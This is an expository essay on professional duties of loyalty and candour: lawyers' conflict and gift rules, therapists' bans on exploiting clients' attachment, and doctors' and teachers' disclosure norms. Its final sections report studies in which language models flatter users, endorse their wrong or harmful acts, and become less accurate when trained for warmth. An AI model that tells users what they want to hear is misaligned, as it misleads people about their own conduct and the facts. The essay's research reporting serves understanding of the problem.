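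Rule 1.8(b) governs how a lawyer uses a client's information, which is separate from whether she keeps it confidential. In the comment's example, a client plans to buy and develop several parcels of land. His lawyer may not buy one of them in competition with him or suggest that another client do so. But a lawyer who learns during one case how a government agency interprets a trade law may use that knowledge for her other clients, because this doesn't harm the first client. The rule is more lenient than English fiduciary law, which required the solicitor in *Boardman* to give up a profit even though the trust had gained from what he did.

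Both rules also bind everyone else in the lawyer's firm, so her partner cannot buy the cabin at a bargain price on her behalf. The ban on sexual relations, Rule 1.8(j), applies only to the lawyer herself.

The American Bar Association added that ban in 2002, according to the legal ethics blog IPethicsLaw. The blog reports that many lawyers still regard an affair between consenting adults as none of the bar's business. The official comment gives several reasons for the ban. The relationship between lawyer and client is almost always unequal, an emotionally involved lawyer may lose her judgment, and it becomes harder to tell which of the client's confidences the law protects. The client's feelings also make it unlikely that he can give adequate informed consent. The rule therefore applies even if he agrees and comes to no harm.

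A complete ban will prohibit some relationships that would have done no damage. The alternative is to judge each affair under the general conflict rule, which Maine tried. When it first adopted the Model Rules, it left out the ban in Rule 1.8(j), over the objections of a minority of its task force, but warned that it did not approve of such relationships. *#MeToo* (2020), an article on lawyers' relationships with clients, recounts that Maine reversed itself in 2018 after recognising that the general rule was insufficient. That conclusion was a committee's judgment, not a measurement of harm.

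### Gifts and undue influence

The husband may give his lawyer a bottle of wine when the case ends. She may not ask him for a valuable watch, or draft a will in which he leaves her one, unless they are related. The State Bar of California's *Rule 1.8.3 Gifts from Client* (2018) also allows a lawyer to draft such a document if an independent lawyer has advised the client and certified that review. The client's own consent is not enough without this review by someone who has nothing to gain.

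If he gives her the watch without any hint from her, the Model Rules do not forbid her to accept it. But he may later ask a court to undo the gift for undue influence, which means using a position of trust or power to get someone to do something he would not freely have done. Normally, a person who wants a gift back has to prove that something was wrong with it. When a client gives something to his lawyer, the law assumes from the start that something was wrong, and the American Bar Association says the doctrine treats such gifts as "presumptively fraudulent".

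The lawyer can rebut this presumption by proving that the client understood what he was doing and acted freely. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she loses the watch. Her best evidence would be that he had talked it over with another lawyer first. English law has a similar presumption for gifts that ordinary motives do not readily explain. It assumes that solicitors have influence over their clients and doctors over their patients, but in most other relationships the person challenging the gift has to prove that influence.

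Putting the burden of proof on the lawyer makes sense because she could easily have obtained the evidence. An hour with an independent adviser would have cost little compared with the watch. If the husband has died and his children are challenging the gift, they may have only suspicion to offer.

### Candid advice

A lawyer can avoid every conflict of interest and still fail her client by telling him what he wants to hear. Rule 2.1 requires her to exercise independent judgment and give candid advice, and its wording has barely changed since 1983, according to Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025). If he wants to spend $30,000 fighting over a boat worth $10,000, she has to tell him that this is a bad idea. The comments in Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-502.1. Advisor* let her put it as gently as honesty permits, but she can't withhold the advice because it might upset him. Language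 models that tell users what they want to hear would not meet this standard.

In general she can wait to give advice until he asks, but if he plans to hide savings in his brother's account, she may have to speak up because of the legal consequences. She can just answer a narrow technical question from an experienced client, but a client who has never dealt with lawyers may need to hear that his situation involves more than the question he asked. According to the comments, family cases can also raise problems that call for a psychologist or social worker, and she should recommend one where a competent lawyer would.

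Candour is harder to enforce than the rules on business deals with clients. If a lawyer buys a client's cabin, there are records of the sale, but a lawyer who softened her advice to please a client can usually say it was her honest opinion at the time.

### Are these duties just contract terms?

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, American scholars of law and economics, argued in 1993 that fiduciary duties have no special moral status. As Benthall and Shekman explain the reasoning, the husband cannot write a contract that covers everything his lawyer might do, and he cannot afford to monitor her. Courts therefore fill the gaps with the terms the two would have chosen if bargaining had cost them nothing. She charges a little more to make up for the opportunities she gives up to stay loyal, and he gets an adviser he can trust. On this contractarian view, the duties are defaults, so people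 who prefer other terms should be free to agree on them.

The theory explains why the duties are so open-ended and why informed consent permits so many conflicts. It has more trouble explaining the rules that consent cannot change. A client's consent does not permit an affair with his lawyer, and he can give up his right to sue her for future malpractice only if another lawyer represents him in making that agreement. *Rukhadze* is also difficult for the theory. According to the *Accounting for Profits* note, a fiduciary must give up the profit even if the principal would have consented if asked. If the duty were whatever the two would have agreed, this hypothetical consent should be a defence.

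A contractarian can answer that sensible people would have chosen strict rules in advance. Under the profit rule, a fiduciary has to ask for permission instead of guessing whether it would be given, and a man might well want to rule out an affair with his lawyer before he is lonely and in the middle of a divorce. This is a fair answer, but it gives up much of what made the theory distinctive, because an imaginary bargain that overrides the agreement two people actually made has much the same effect as the plain claim that the weaker party needs protection.

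Lange does not try to settle the dispute, but he holds that the duties go beyond the terms the parties agreed to. The difference matters most when a company advises the public on standard terms. If the duties are only defaults, the company might be able to remove them by stating in those terms that it owes its customers no loyalty. On Lange's view, a court would still have to ask what the company had led its customers to rely on.

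## Why may a therapist not exploit a client's attachment, even with consent?

Lawyers may not start affairs with clients, mainly because the relationship is unequal and an affair impairs the lawyer's judgment. Therapists have a further reason not to, since the treatment itself can make a client fall in love with them.

### Freud on transference-love

Suppose the husband tells his therapist, in the third month, that he is in love with her. For an hour a week she gives him her full attention, remembers what he has told her and never asks him to listen to her own problems. He knows so little about her that he can imagine the rest. Some of the feeling may also be transference, meaning that it comes from an earlier relationship. His father left, and he now spends the day before each session worrying that she will cancel. Therapists call her own emotional response to him countertransference. She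 might feel flattered, or protective because he reminds her of her brother.

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, discussed the case of a woman who falls in love with her male analyst in a 1915 paper, "Observations on Transference-Love". He thought the analyst would ruin the treatment if he either told her to suppress her feelings or returned them.

If the analyst tells the patient to suppress her feelings, he wastes what the treatment has brought to light. Freud compared this to summoning a spirit from the underworld and sending it back without asking it a question. If the analyst returns her love, she repeats with him the pattern she entered treatment to understand, which Freud called a triumph for the patient and a defeat for the treatment. He also rejected the compromise of pretending to feel a little affection, because the treatment depends on honesty and the analyst might not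 be able to stop there. The analyst should keep the love in the open and explore with her where it came from. The husband's therapist might ask him who else he has waited for so anxiously.

Freud regarded transference-love, a patient's love for the analyst, as real love. He admitted that ordinary love also repeats childhood patterns, and thought transference-love differed mainly in being less free and blinder to consequences. He objected to exploiting it because the analyst provokes it by starting the treatment, just as a doctor has a patient undress for an examination, and so may take no personal advantage of it. In Freud's view, the patient's willingness does not change this and only leaves the analyst with the whole responsibility.

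Therapists disagree about how widely the idea of transference applies. Freud had in mind patients who came almost every day. Later writers broadened the term to cover nearly any feeling between a therapist and a client, and some analysts hold that transference never ends. Many therapists who use other methods, such as helping a client face a phobia step by step, do not use the concept at all. Transference is also hard to test. If the husband still loves his therapist five years after treatment, no experiment can show how much of his love comes from his feelings about his father and how much from liking her sense of humour.

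This dispute matters little during the therapy but much more afterwards. While he is her client, he is attached to her, he needs her help and she knows his weak points, whatever caused the attachment.

### How advice became law

Freud's paper was only advice, and he and his circle set a poor example before and after he wrote it. *A Cautionary Tale About Boundary Violations in Psychodynamic Psychotherapy and Psychoanalysis* recounts that Carl Jung had an intense affair with his patient Sabina Spielrein. Sandor Ferenczi had sexual relationships with two of his patients, a mother and her daughter, and later married the mother. Freud treated the daughter for a time and sent Ferenczi reports about her.

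Freud did harm without having an affair. He was analysing Horace Frink, an American psychiatrist who was treating a married heiress, Angelika Bijur. Freud suggested that Frink divorce his wife and marry Bijur, and apparently thought that she might give money to psychoanalytic causes. They married, but the marriage failed and Frink attempted suicide several times. South Carolina now has a rule that a decision about marital status belongs to the client, which would have forbidden Freud's advice.

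Medicine's prohibition on sex with patients is much older and, as Pope (2001) points out in *Sex Between Therapists and Clients*, appears in the Hippocratic Oath. But an oath does little unless somebody hears complaints and can impose a penalty, and for therapists in the United States this began to happen on a large scale only in the 1970s. The sex researchers William Masters and Virginia Johnson had found that a surprising number of their research participants had had sex with a therapist. They concluded that such therapists should be prosecuted for rape, whoever had started it. During that decade, the American Psychological Association and the American Psychiatric Association added explicit bans to their codes. In *Roy v. Hartogs* (1976), one of the first cases that a woman won against her therapist, the court found common agreement from Freud onwards that such intimacy does harm. By 2001,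 according to Pope, every state prohibited sex with clients through licensing rules, and some had made it a crime.

### Simmons v. United States

An affair between adults does not normally entitle either of them to damages, so courts had to explain what a therapist had done wrong by having one with a client. Judge Tang did so for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *Simmons v. United States* (1986).

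Jerrie Simmons, a member of the Chehalis Tribe, began counselling in 1973 with Ted Kammers, a social worker at the federal Indian Health Service. She had suffered physical, sexual and emotional abuse as a child, and she was divorced and pregnant with her fourth child. In October 1978, after five years of what the court called successful therapy, she told Kammers that she felt attracted to him, and he encouraged her to act on it. They first had intercourse on an out-of-town trip the following January, and the relationship continued while he kept counselling her. A year later the tribe's chairwoman told Kammers's supervisor of her concern, but the supervisor did nothing.

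Simmons moved to Seattle in August 1980, and the counselling continued, mostly by telephone, until July 1981. She grew anxious and depressed, entered hospital for psychiatric treatment in May 1982 and attempted suicide that November. In February 1983 a psychiatrist told her that Kammers's conduct had caused her illness. Three months later she filed a claim against the government. The judge awarded her $150,000 after a trial without a jury.

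The government appealed, arguing that Simmons had missed the two-year deadline for claims and that Kammers had been acting for himself, since an affair was not part of his job. It did not argue that she had consented, but in both arguments it treated the relationship as an ordinary romance. It maintained that she had known for years that "her love affair with a married man" was hurting her.

Tang answered that this missed the point of her complaint. Laura Brown, a psychologist who later treated Simmons, had testified that when therapy works, the client comes to regard the therapist somewhat as a child regards a parent. The therapist needs that authority to help. If he then has sex with the client, she may suffer the same kinds of harm as a child abused by a parent. Simmons had developed a normal transference, and Kammers had made use of it when his job was to help her work through it. The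 court called this mishandling the transference, and noted that other courts had uniformly treated it as malpractice or gross negligence.

The court rejected both arguments on this reasoning. The two years began only when Simmons knew what had caused her injury. She had known that she was miserable, but until the psychiatrist explained the cause, she thought it was because she was "a terrible person", and her dependence on Kammers had made it hard to suspect him. The government was responsible because it had hired Kammers to counsel her, and his abuse of transference was inseparable from the counselling. Some of the kissing and touching had also taken place during sessions. The court upheld a separate finding that the supervisor had been negligent, and it refused to limit her damages to the final months of the relationship.

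The judgment mistakenly describes countertransference as the proper therapeutic response, one that avoids emotional involvement. The term refers to the therapist's own emotional reaction. According to the judgment, the law is harder on therapists than on lawyers, ministers or gynaecologists because only therapists offer a treatment based on handling transference. This explanation is a more serious problem, because a therapist who treats phobias with step-by-step exercises could reply that he had no transference to handle. The professional codes avoid this problem because they ban sex with clients without mentioning transference.

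### Why is consent not enough?

The husband is an adult who makes his own decisions. If he and his therapist both want an affair, why should a licensing board object?

The husband's consent is unlikely to be well informed, because he cannot tell how much of his love comes from the therapist herself and how much from the therapy. Simmons learned what had happened to her only when another professional explained it, more than four years after the relationship began. The husband's therapist could try to explain the therapy's effect to him beforehand, but to do so properly she would have to help him examine his feelings for her, which is the treatment she wants to abandon.

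A therapist can also produce the client's consent. If she knows that he fears being left, she could be warm one week and distant the next until he would agree to almost anything. A lawyer would recognise this as a form of undue influence, even though the client would experience it as falling in love.

Many therapists who exploit a client's attachment do not think they are manipulating anyone. *A Cautionary Tale* distinguishes predators, who feel no guilt, from "lovesick" therapists, who typically become involved with a single patient after a crisis such as the breakdown of their own marriage. Lovesick therapists convince themselves that their love is real and has nothing to do with transference. Some insist that the relationship was in the patient's interest, or point out that the patient felt better. A rule requiring therapists to check that the client's consent was genuine would not stop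 them, because they would sincerely report that it was.

Even well-informed and freely given consent would not preserve the therapy. The husband came for help deciding whether to leave his wife, and his therapist cannot help him think clearly about that if she hopes he will leave.

The ban on sex with clients needs only the claim that a client's consent, real or not, does not release the therapist from her duty. A judge may not take a present from one side in a lawsuit, however freely that side gives it. The rule against sex with clients likewise restricts and punishes only the therapist. Clemens, Brähler and Fegert (2021) make a stronger claim in *#patientstoo*, that sexual contact between a healthcare professional and a patient can never be consensual. This is hard to defend for every case, because people in therapy marry, sell houses and write wills, and the law normally accepts that they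 mean it.

### How common is it, and how much harm does it do?

Pope combined eight national surveys, published between 1977 and 1994, in which 5,148 American therapists answered anonymously. Overall, 4.4% reported having had sex with at least one client, including about 7% of the men and 1.5% of the women. Pope estimates that the rate fell by about 10% a year. In the first survey, 12.1% of male psychologists reported erotic contact with a client of the opposite sex, while in the last, 3.6% of male social workers reported sex with a client. He finds no significant difference between the professions once he accounts for the date of the survey.

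The decline may be real, but therapists may also have become less willing to admit, even anonymously, to something that could cost them their licence. Response rates ranged from 26% to 70%, and therapists with something to hide had a reason not to respond. The numbers were higher for former clients. In a 1987 survey, 14% of male and 8% of female psychologists said they had had sex with a former client.

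Asking patients avoids relying on offenders to confess. Clemens and colleagues did this in Germany, where sex with a patient during treatment is a crime. Between February and April 2020, a research institute visited randomly chosen households across the country and asked one member of each, aged 14 or over, to complete a questionnaire and seal it in an envelope. Of the households contacted, 44% took part, which gave 2,503 responses. Twenty-eight women (2.2%) and 10 men (0.8%) reported sexual contact with a healthcare professional during treatment, which could mean anything from groping to intercourse. Over a third of them had been under 18 at the time.

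The survey covered psychotherapists, doctors, nurses, physiotherapists and others. Of the 36 people who named the professional's occupation, seven named a psychotherapist. That is a large share, since only 7% to 10% of Germans have ever had psychotherapy. If the sample was typical, it included roughly 175 to 250 people who had been in psychotherapy, and seven cases would be about 3% or 4% of them. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

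Slightly more than half of those who were adults at the time said the contact was consensual. Clemens and colleagues take this as a sign that the patients did not understand how unusual the relationship was. That is possible, but they did not ask the patients about this, and they acknowledge that some may have known the professional before treatment began.

The best-known figures on harm, which the German survey did not measure, come from American psychologists who described patients whose earlier therapists had had sex with them. In 1983 Jacqueline Bouhoutsos and colleagues published a survey of 704 psychologists in California, who described 559 such patients and reported ill effects in 90%. Kenneth Pope and Valerie Vetter later collected 958 cases in a national survey. Again about 90% of the patients had suffered harm, as had 80% of those with whom the sex began only after therapy had ended.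 About 11% had needed hospital treatment, 14% had attempted suicide and 1% had killed themselves. Only 17% of those harmed had recovered fully.

These percentages do not measure the risk to an average client. People who suffer after such a relationship are more likely to look for another therapist, so the method probably misses many who came to no harm. It also misses those who were so badly hurt that they never trusted a therapist again, or who died first. Two psychologists may have described the same patient without knowing it. The later therapist also had to judge what had caused the patient's distress, and in many cases there were other possible causes. About a third of the patients in Pope and Vetter's survey had suffered incest or other sexual abuse as children, and 10% had been raped. Pope mentions studies with matched comparison groups, such as patients who had had sex with a doctor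 who was not their therapist, but he does not give their results.

The surveys nevertheless document serious harm to hundreds of people. Sex with a therapist has no therapeutic benefit that could outweigh this harm, so a ban can be justified without knowing whether the true rate of harm is 90% or 40%.

### What the psychologists' code requires

The version of the American Psychological Association's code that took effect in January 2017 covers sex in a few short standards and subtler problems in longer ones.

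Under Standard 3.05, a psychologist has a "multiple relationship" if she has a second role with her client, has a relationship with someone close to him, or promises him another relationship in the future. She must not enter one if it could reasonably be expected to impair her work or risk exploiting or harming him. Otherwise it is not unethical. If a client is the only plumber in a small town, his therapist can probably pay him to fix a tap, but she should not go into business with him.

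Standard 3.08 forbids psychologists to exploit anyone over whom they have authority, including students and employees. It makes no exception for consent, and it covers non-sexual exploitation too. *A Cautionary Tale* describes a patient who left most of her $5 million estate to a research organisation that her psychiatrist ran, and set up large trusts for him and his family. Her son accused the psychiatrist of brainwashing her. The two settled out of court, so nobody established whether the accusation was true. A psychologist who cultivated a client's devotion to obtain such a gift would break the standard.

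Standard 10.05 forbids psychologists to have sex with current therapy clients, without exception. Other standards extend the ban to a client's close relatives and partners, and forbid psychologists to take on former lovers as clients. Lawyers have a looser rule and may continue a sexual relationship that began before they represented the client. A lawyer can competently draft a contract for someone she loves, but a therapy client has to be able to describe his love life without caring how his therapist feels about it.

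Standard 10.08 bans sex with former clients for at least two years after therapy ends. After that, sex is still forbidden "except in the most unusual circumstances", and the psychologist must prove that she has not exploited the client. The factors include how long and intense the therapy was, how it ended, the client's history and present mental state, and whether she hinted during treatment that they might be together later. A therapist who told the husband that she wished they had met somewhere else would find it very hard to defend a sexual relationship with him, however long she had waited.

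Standard 10.10 obliges a psychologist to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it. This is difficult when the client is attached, because he may want to continue indefinitely and the therapist earns a fee for every session. AI companions raise a similar problem, since an attached user keeps coming back. When the therapist does end therapy, the code requires her to prepare the client for it where possible and, as appropriate, suggest other therapists, rather than simply stop answering his calls.

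### Two years or for ever?

The American Psychiatric Association bans sexual relationships with former patients, no matter how long ago treatment ended. Until 1989 it judged these relationships case by case. It then declared them almost always unethical, and in 1993 it adopted the full ban. In a survey of American psychiatrists published in 1987, 98% of those who replied said that sex with a current patient was always inappropriate, but almost 30% thought the prohibition ended when treatment did.

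A permanent ban makes sense if transference never ends, but therapy is supposed to help people make their own decisions, and it would be strange if having been in therapy left them unable to make this one for the rest of their lives. The ban also covers people in very different positions from Simmons, such as someone who saw a psychiatrist six times about a fear of flying twenty years ago. Florida's psychology board had a related rule that treated the relationship between psychologist and client as lasting in perpetuity, and it disciplined a psychologist who became involved with a woman for whom he had once been an expert witness in a custody case. A Florida court ruled that the perpetuity clause violated the state constitution's protection of privacy.

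A better argument for a permanent ban concerns what happens during the therapy. If the husband's therapist knows that she may date him two years after they finish, she has an interest in ending the treatment early and in remaining attractive to him until then. A permanent ban removes that temptation, while the two-year rule only weakens it, although it does prevent her from ending therapy one day and dating him the next. In Germany, by contrast, the chamber of psychotherapists forbids any private contact with former patients for one year, according to Clemens and colleagues.

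The American Psychological Association has been rewriting its code, but the draft leaves the two-year rule in place. *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), released as a draft in December 2024, extends the ban from sex to "sexualized conduct", with text messages as an example. It also expressly bars psychologists from ending services with a client to get round the rules on sex. Psychologists who do not provide mental health services, such as consultants to companies, would face no fixed waiting period but would have to show that a relationship with a former client was not exploitative. Public comment closed in March 2025. The programme for the association's August 2026 convention still listed a session on the current draft, so the 2017 version appears to remain in force.

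The Psychology Board of Australia's new code binds every psychologist in the country, while the Australian Psychological Society keeps its own code for its members, according to *Global Developments in Ethics Relevant to Psychology*, a summary from the International Association of Applied Psychology.

### Can boundaries be too rigid?

Suppose the husband's mother dies and he asks his therapist to come to the funeral. She wants to go and thinks it would help him, but she refuses because a colleague once faced a complaint about something similar. Critics of strict boundaries call this defensive practice. It protects the therapist at the client's expense, which is a small breach of loyalty.

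Going to the funeral for his sake would be only a boundary crossing, whereas an affair would be a boundary violation. *A Cautionary Tale* accepts that minor crossings are common and may even help the treatment, but it also describes a typical slide towards sex. The sessions become more social, the therapist starts to confide in the patient, they touch, she stops sending bills, and they meet for drinks. On this view, a strict rule against the early steps would prevent the sex.

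This sequence comes from looking back at cases that ended badly. Most therapists who have accepted a cup of coffee from a client never slept with him, but a study that starts with affairs leaves them out. The sequence is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as a reason to ban every step. The article recommends that a therapist who notices it in her own work consult a colleague who is not emotionally involved. She could also ask the colleague about attending the funeral, and go if the colleague agreed that her attendance was for the husband's sake.

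The charge of paternalism has some force against a permanent ban on relationships with former clients, because such a ban overrides a choice that the client may be competent to make. It has much less force against a ban during therapy. Freud thought he knew whom Frink should marry, and *A Cautionary Tale* suggests that at least some violations happen because therapists act on a belief that they know what is best for a patient. A boundary that keeps therapists out of their clients' love lives also protects clients from that kind of paternalism.

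## How do doctors and teachers keep superior insight from becoming control?

Freud meddled in Frink's marriage because he was confident that he knew what was good for Frink. Doctors and teachers often do know better than the people they serve, and they can't do their jobs without acting on that knowledge, so a ban like the one on affairs wouldn't work. They have had to work out how to use their insight and still leave people in charge of their own lives.

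### From the doctor's judgment to the patient's

*Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the D.C. Circuit, is the best-known American case on what doctors must tell patients. Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI typist, began to have severe pain between his shoulder blades in December 1958. William Spence, a neurosurgeon, suspected a ruptured disc and told him he needed an operation to remove part of a vertebra. Canterbury did not ask for details. When his mother asked by telephone whether the operation was serious, Spence replied that it was no more serious than any other. The day after the surgery, Canterbury fell out of his hospital bed, and a few hours later he was paralysed from the waist down. He recovered only partly and still needed crutches at the trial nine years later.

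Spence testified that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis even if the patient has no accident afterwards. He thought telling patients this was bad medicine, because it might scare them away from surgery they needed or upset them so much that the surgery failed. This is benevolent paternalism, which means making a choice for someone, or withholding the information they need to make it, for their own good.

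American law already required a patient's consent to an operation, and a surgeon who operated without it committed battery. Courts had also begun to hold doctors liable for failing to explain risks, but most asked only whether local doctors customarily explained them. Under this rule, a doctor could withhold a risk of paralysis if other local doctors customarily did the same. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that test. The judges doubted that any real custom existed, and suspected that doctors who testified to one would merely describe what they themselves would do.

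The judges also thought the decision was often not a medical one. Spence knew far more than Canterbury about spines, but he had no special knowledge of whether Canterbury would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of paralysis to be rid of his pain. The court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Spence should have told him. Canada's Supreme Court later relied on the ruling when it also replaced the doctor's standard with the patient's.

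### What must a doctor disclose?

Under *Canterbury*, a doctor must disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position, as the doctor knows or should know it, would probably consider the risk significant in deciding whether to have the treatment.

Whether a risk is material depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and on the patient's circumstances. A small chance of paralysis can be material when the alternative is living with back pain, while a small chance of a mild rash is not. A slight risk of numb fingers might be trivial to most people but decisive for a violinist, so a surgeon who knows that her patient plays for a living has to tell him about it. Doctors need not mention dangers that people generally know about, such as infection after surgery.

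The doctor has a duty to volunteer the information, because a patient who knows no medicine does not know what to ask and usually has only his doctor to tell him. Canterbury had asked nothing, and the court still thought a jury could find that Spence had wronged him. A signature cannot replace the explanation either. Canterbury's mother signed a consent form at the hospital, but only after the operation.

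The court allowed two exceptions. In an emergency, a doctor may treat an unconscious patient without waiting to explain. Under therapeutic privilege, she may also withhold information if disclosing it would threaten the patient's well-being, for example by leaving him too distraught to make a rational decision. The judges kept this privilege narrow because otherwise it "might devour the disclosure rule itself". A doctor cannot use it merely because the patient might refuse treatment she thinks he needs, and she must produce evidence that it applies. Spence had no evidence that Canterbury was unusually fragile, and he could at least have told Canterbury's mother.

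Enforcement is weaker than the principle. A patient can win damages only if the undisclosed risk occurred and a prudent person told of it would have refused the treatment. If Spence had concealed the risk from a hundred patients, about one of them would have had a claim.

### Recommending and manipulating

A doctor can disclose the risks of a treatment and still recommend it. Spence could have told Canterbury that one patient in a hundred ends up paralysed, explained what would probably happen to the disc without surgery, and advised him to have the operation. Most patients want to know what their doctor would do.

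The court required consent to be "free from imposition upon the patient", but did not say where persuasion becomes imposition. A sensible line separates giving someone reasons that he can examine and reject from getting his agreement in a way that depends on his not noticing how it was obtained. Suppose a surgeon knows that her patient dreads becoming a burden to his mother. She may tell him that his mother will probably have to look after him if he does nothing, as long as this is true and relevant to his choice. If she mentions his mother only because she has noticed that he agrees to anything when he feels guilty, she is manipulating him, even if the operation is a good idea. Telling him why she mentioned his mother would spoil the effect.

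The better a practitioner understands someone, the more ways she has to do this. A rule about disclosing risks will catch few of them, because everything the surgeon told her patient may have been accurate.

### Teaching people who are still forming their judgment

A doctor can usually assume that adult patients know what they care about, but a teacher's pupils are still working that out, and the teacher influences how they do it. If a girl of fifteen adores her history teacher, she may adopt his politics, his taste in books and his low opinion of her talent for science without judging them for herself. She did not choose him, she can't easily leave his class, and he marks her work. Her agreement protects her much less than an adult patient's would, so the rules for teachers rely more on restricting the teacher.

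The *Model Code of Ethics for Educators* (2023) sets out such rules for American schools up to twelfth grade. NASDTEC (2015), an association of the state officials who oversee teacher training and certification, announced the code's first edition. Because the code is a model, it has only the force that states and school districts choose to give it.

It links most boundary problems to role, time and place. Suppose the history teacher messages the girl from his personal account at eleven at night to ask how she is coping with her parents' divorce. He is acting as her friend, outside working hours, where nobody else at the school can see. He may mean it kindly, but the code expects teachers to deal with students openly and in appropriate settings, and to keep professional and personal online profiles separate. If the contact is open, a colleague or parent can notice a problem the girl is too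 inexperienced to recognise.

Several provisions of the code guard against favouritism, though the code never uses the word. Under these provisions, teachers should avoid second relationships with students that might impair their objectivity, refrain from using their position for personal gain, and consider the implications of giving or accepting gifts. A teacher who buys one girl books and drives her home will find it hard to mark her essays fairly, and even harder to convince her classmates that he does. The provision on gifts is much vaguer than the lawyers' equivalent because it doesn't specify when teachers should refuse one.

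The code prohibits all romantic and sexual relationships with students. With former students, a teacher should consider the possible harm and ensure that the relationship did not start while the student was at school. The code sets no fixed waiting period like the psychologists' two years.

Most university students are adults, so a total ban is harder to justify there. Yale University's policy considers both age and power. It bars teachers from sexual relationships with any undergraduate, including those they will never teach, partly because undergraduates are young and less mature. The ban covers graduate students only if the teacher supervises them or might reasonably expect to.

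Good teachers also try to make themselves unnecessary, which sometimes means not helping. Most doctors and lawyers do not share this aim to the same degree. A maths teacher has failed if he still has to solve his pupils' equations for them at the end of the school year, whereas a surgeon need not teach her patient to operate. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes a mentor whose student keeps coming back with coding problems. After a few of these, the mentor realises that the student is learning only to rely on him, so he stops solving them and talks to the student about practice. The NEA, a large American teachers' union, likewise treats protecting the "freedom to learn" as essential in its code.

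Medicine and teaching therefore share two norms. Professionals should tell people what they need to know, even if they would prefer to hear something else, and should help them become able to manage without professional help. The second norm is weaker in medicine, but the *Canterbury* judges noted that a doctor may have to instruct a patient in the precautions he should take for himself.

### Do AI assistants tell people what they need to hear?

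*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026) found that language models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do. The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others on ordinary requests for advice and on two harder sets of prompts. The first set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The second set described harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and the models approved of 47% of them.

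The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the forum's quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a model that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. People who received sycophantic replies felt surer that they were right. They were also less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the two experiments with imagined quarrels and by 10% in the one with real quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, half apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with three-quarters after a critical one.

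The effect was smallest, about half a point on a seven-point scale, in the real quarrels, which are closest to the husband's situation. Nobody knew who had been at fault in those quarrels either, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as support, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. Still, one short conversation shifted how people judged their own conduct, in the direction the model's replies favoured. A husband who asks whether he was unfair to his wife needs an answer based on what he did.

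Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this willingness to return, not emotional attachment. Many described the sycophantic model as objective or fair. Spence's answer to Mrs Canterbury was also reassuring, and a patient satisfaction survey taken before the operation would not have revealed what was wrong with it.

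The models Cheng and colleagues tested date from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and developers have since worked on reducing sycophancy. Anthropic reports that it halved sycophancy in relationship advice between two versions of Claude, which suggests that newer models may do better. But developers also want their products to be pleasant, which can encourage sycophancy.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher measured that pull in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They had a model rewrite some 3,700 chatbot replies in a warmer style with the same content, then trained five language models on the results. They asked the original and warm versions questions with definite answers, on medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The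 gap was larger for users who were likely to need the models most, growing to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question and to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad.

Training on replies rewritten in a cold, terse style had no such consistent effect, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the extra training, was the cause. With one exception, the warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem.

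Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that a friendly tone did not change how much a reply swayed people's judgments. The results are compatible, because Cheng's team changed the tone of replies but not their verdict, while Ibrahim's team trained models for tone and found that the content changed too. Ibrahim and colleagues used simpler training methods than large companies may use, and most of their questions were factual, so the size of the effect in a commercial assistant is uncertain. They suggest training models on examples of people who disagree warmly, as skilled therapists do, though nobody yet knows whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy. Good doctors show that the two can go together when they give bad news kindly and accurately.

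### Do people learn to manage without them?

To find out whether an assistant builds people's skills, researchers have to take it away and test what people can do alone. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this at a Turkish high school for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 pupils practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or with no AI, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The ordinary chatbot helped pupils solve 48% more practice problems than those without AI, and the hint-giving version 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. On a later test without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had practised without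 AI, so it avoided the damage but produced no extra learning that the test could detect.

Liu and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in adults. In their second experiment, 585 Americans took a short test on fractions and then worked through 11 more problems, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three final problems. People who had used GPT-5 solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. The gap was wider in an earlier version of the experiment, at 57% against 74%, but the way that version excluded weak participants probably exaggerated the difference.

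How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Most of the GPT-5 group (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, and these participants solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and their pay did not depend on solving problems correctly, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about fractions.

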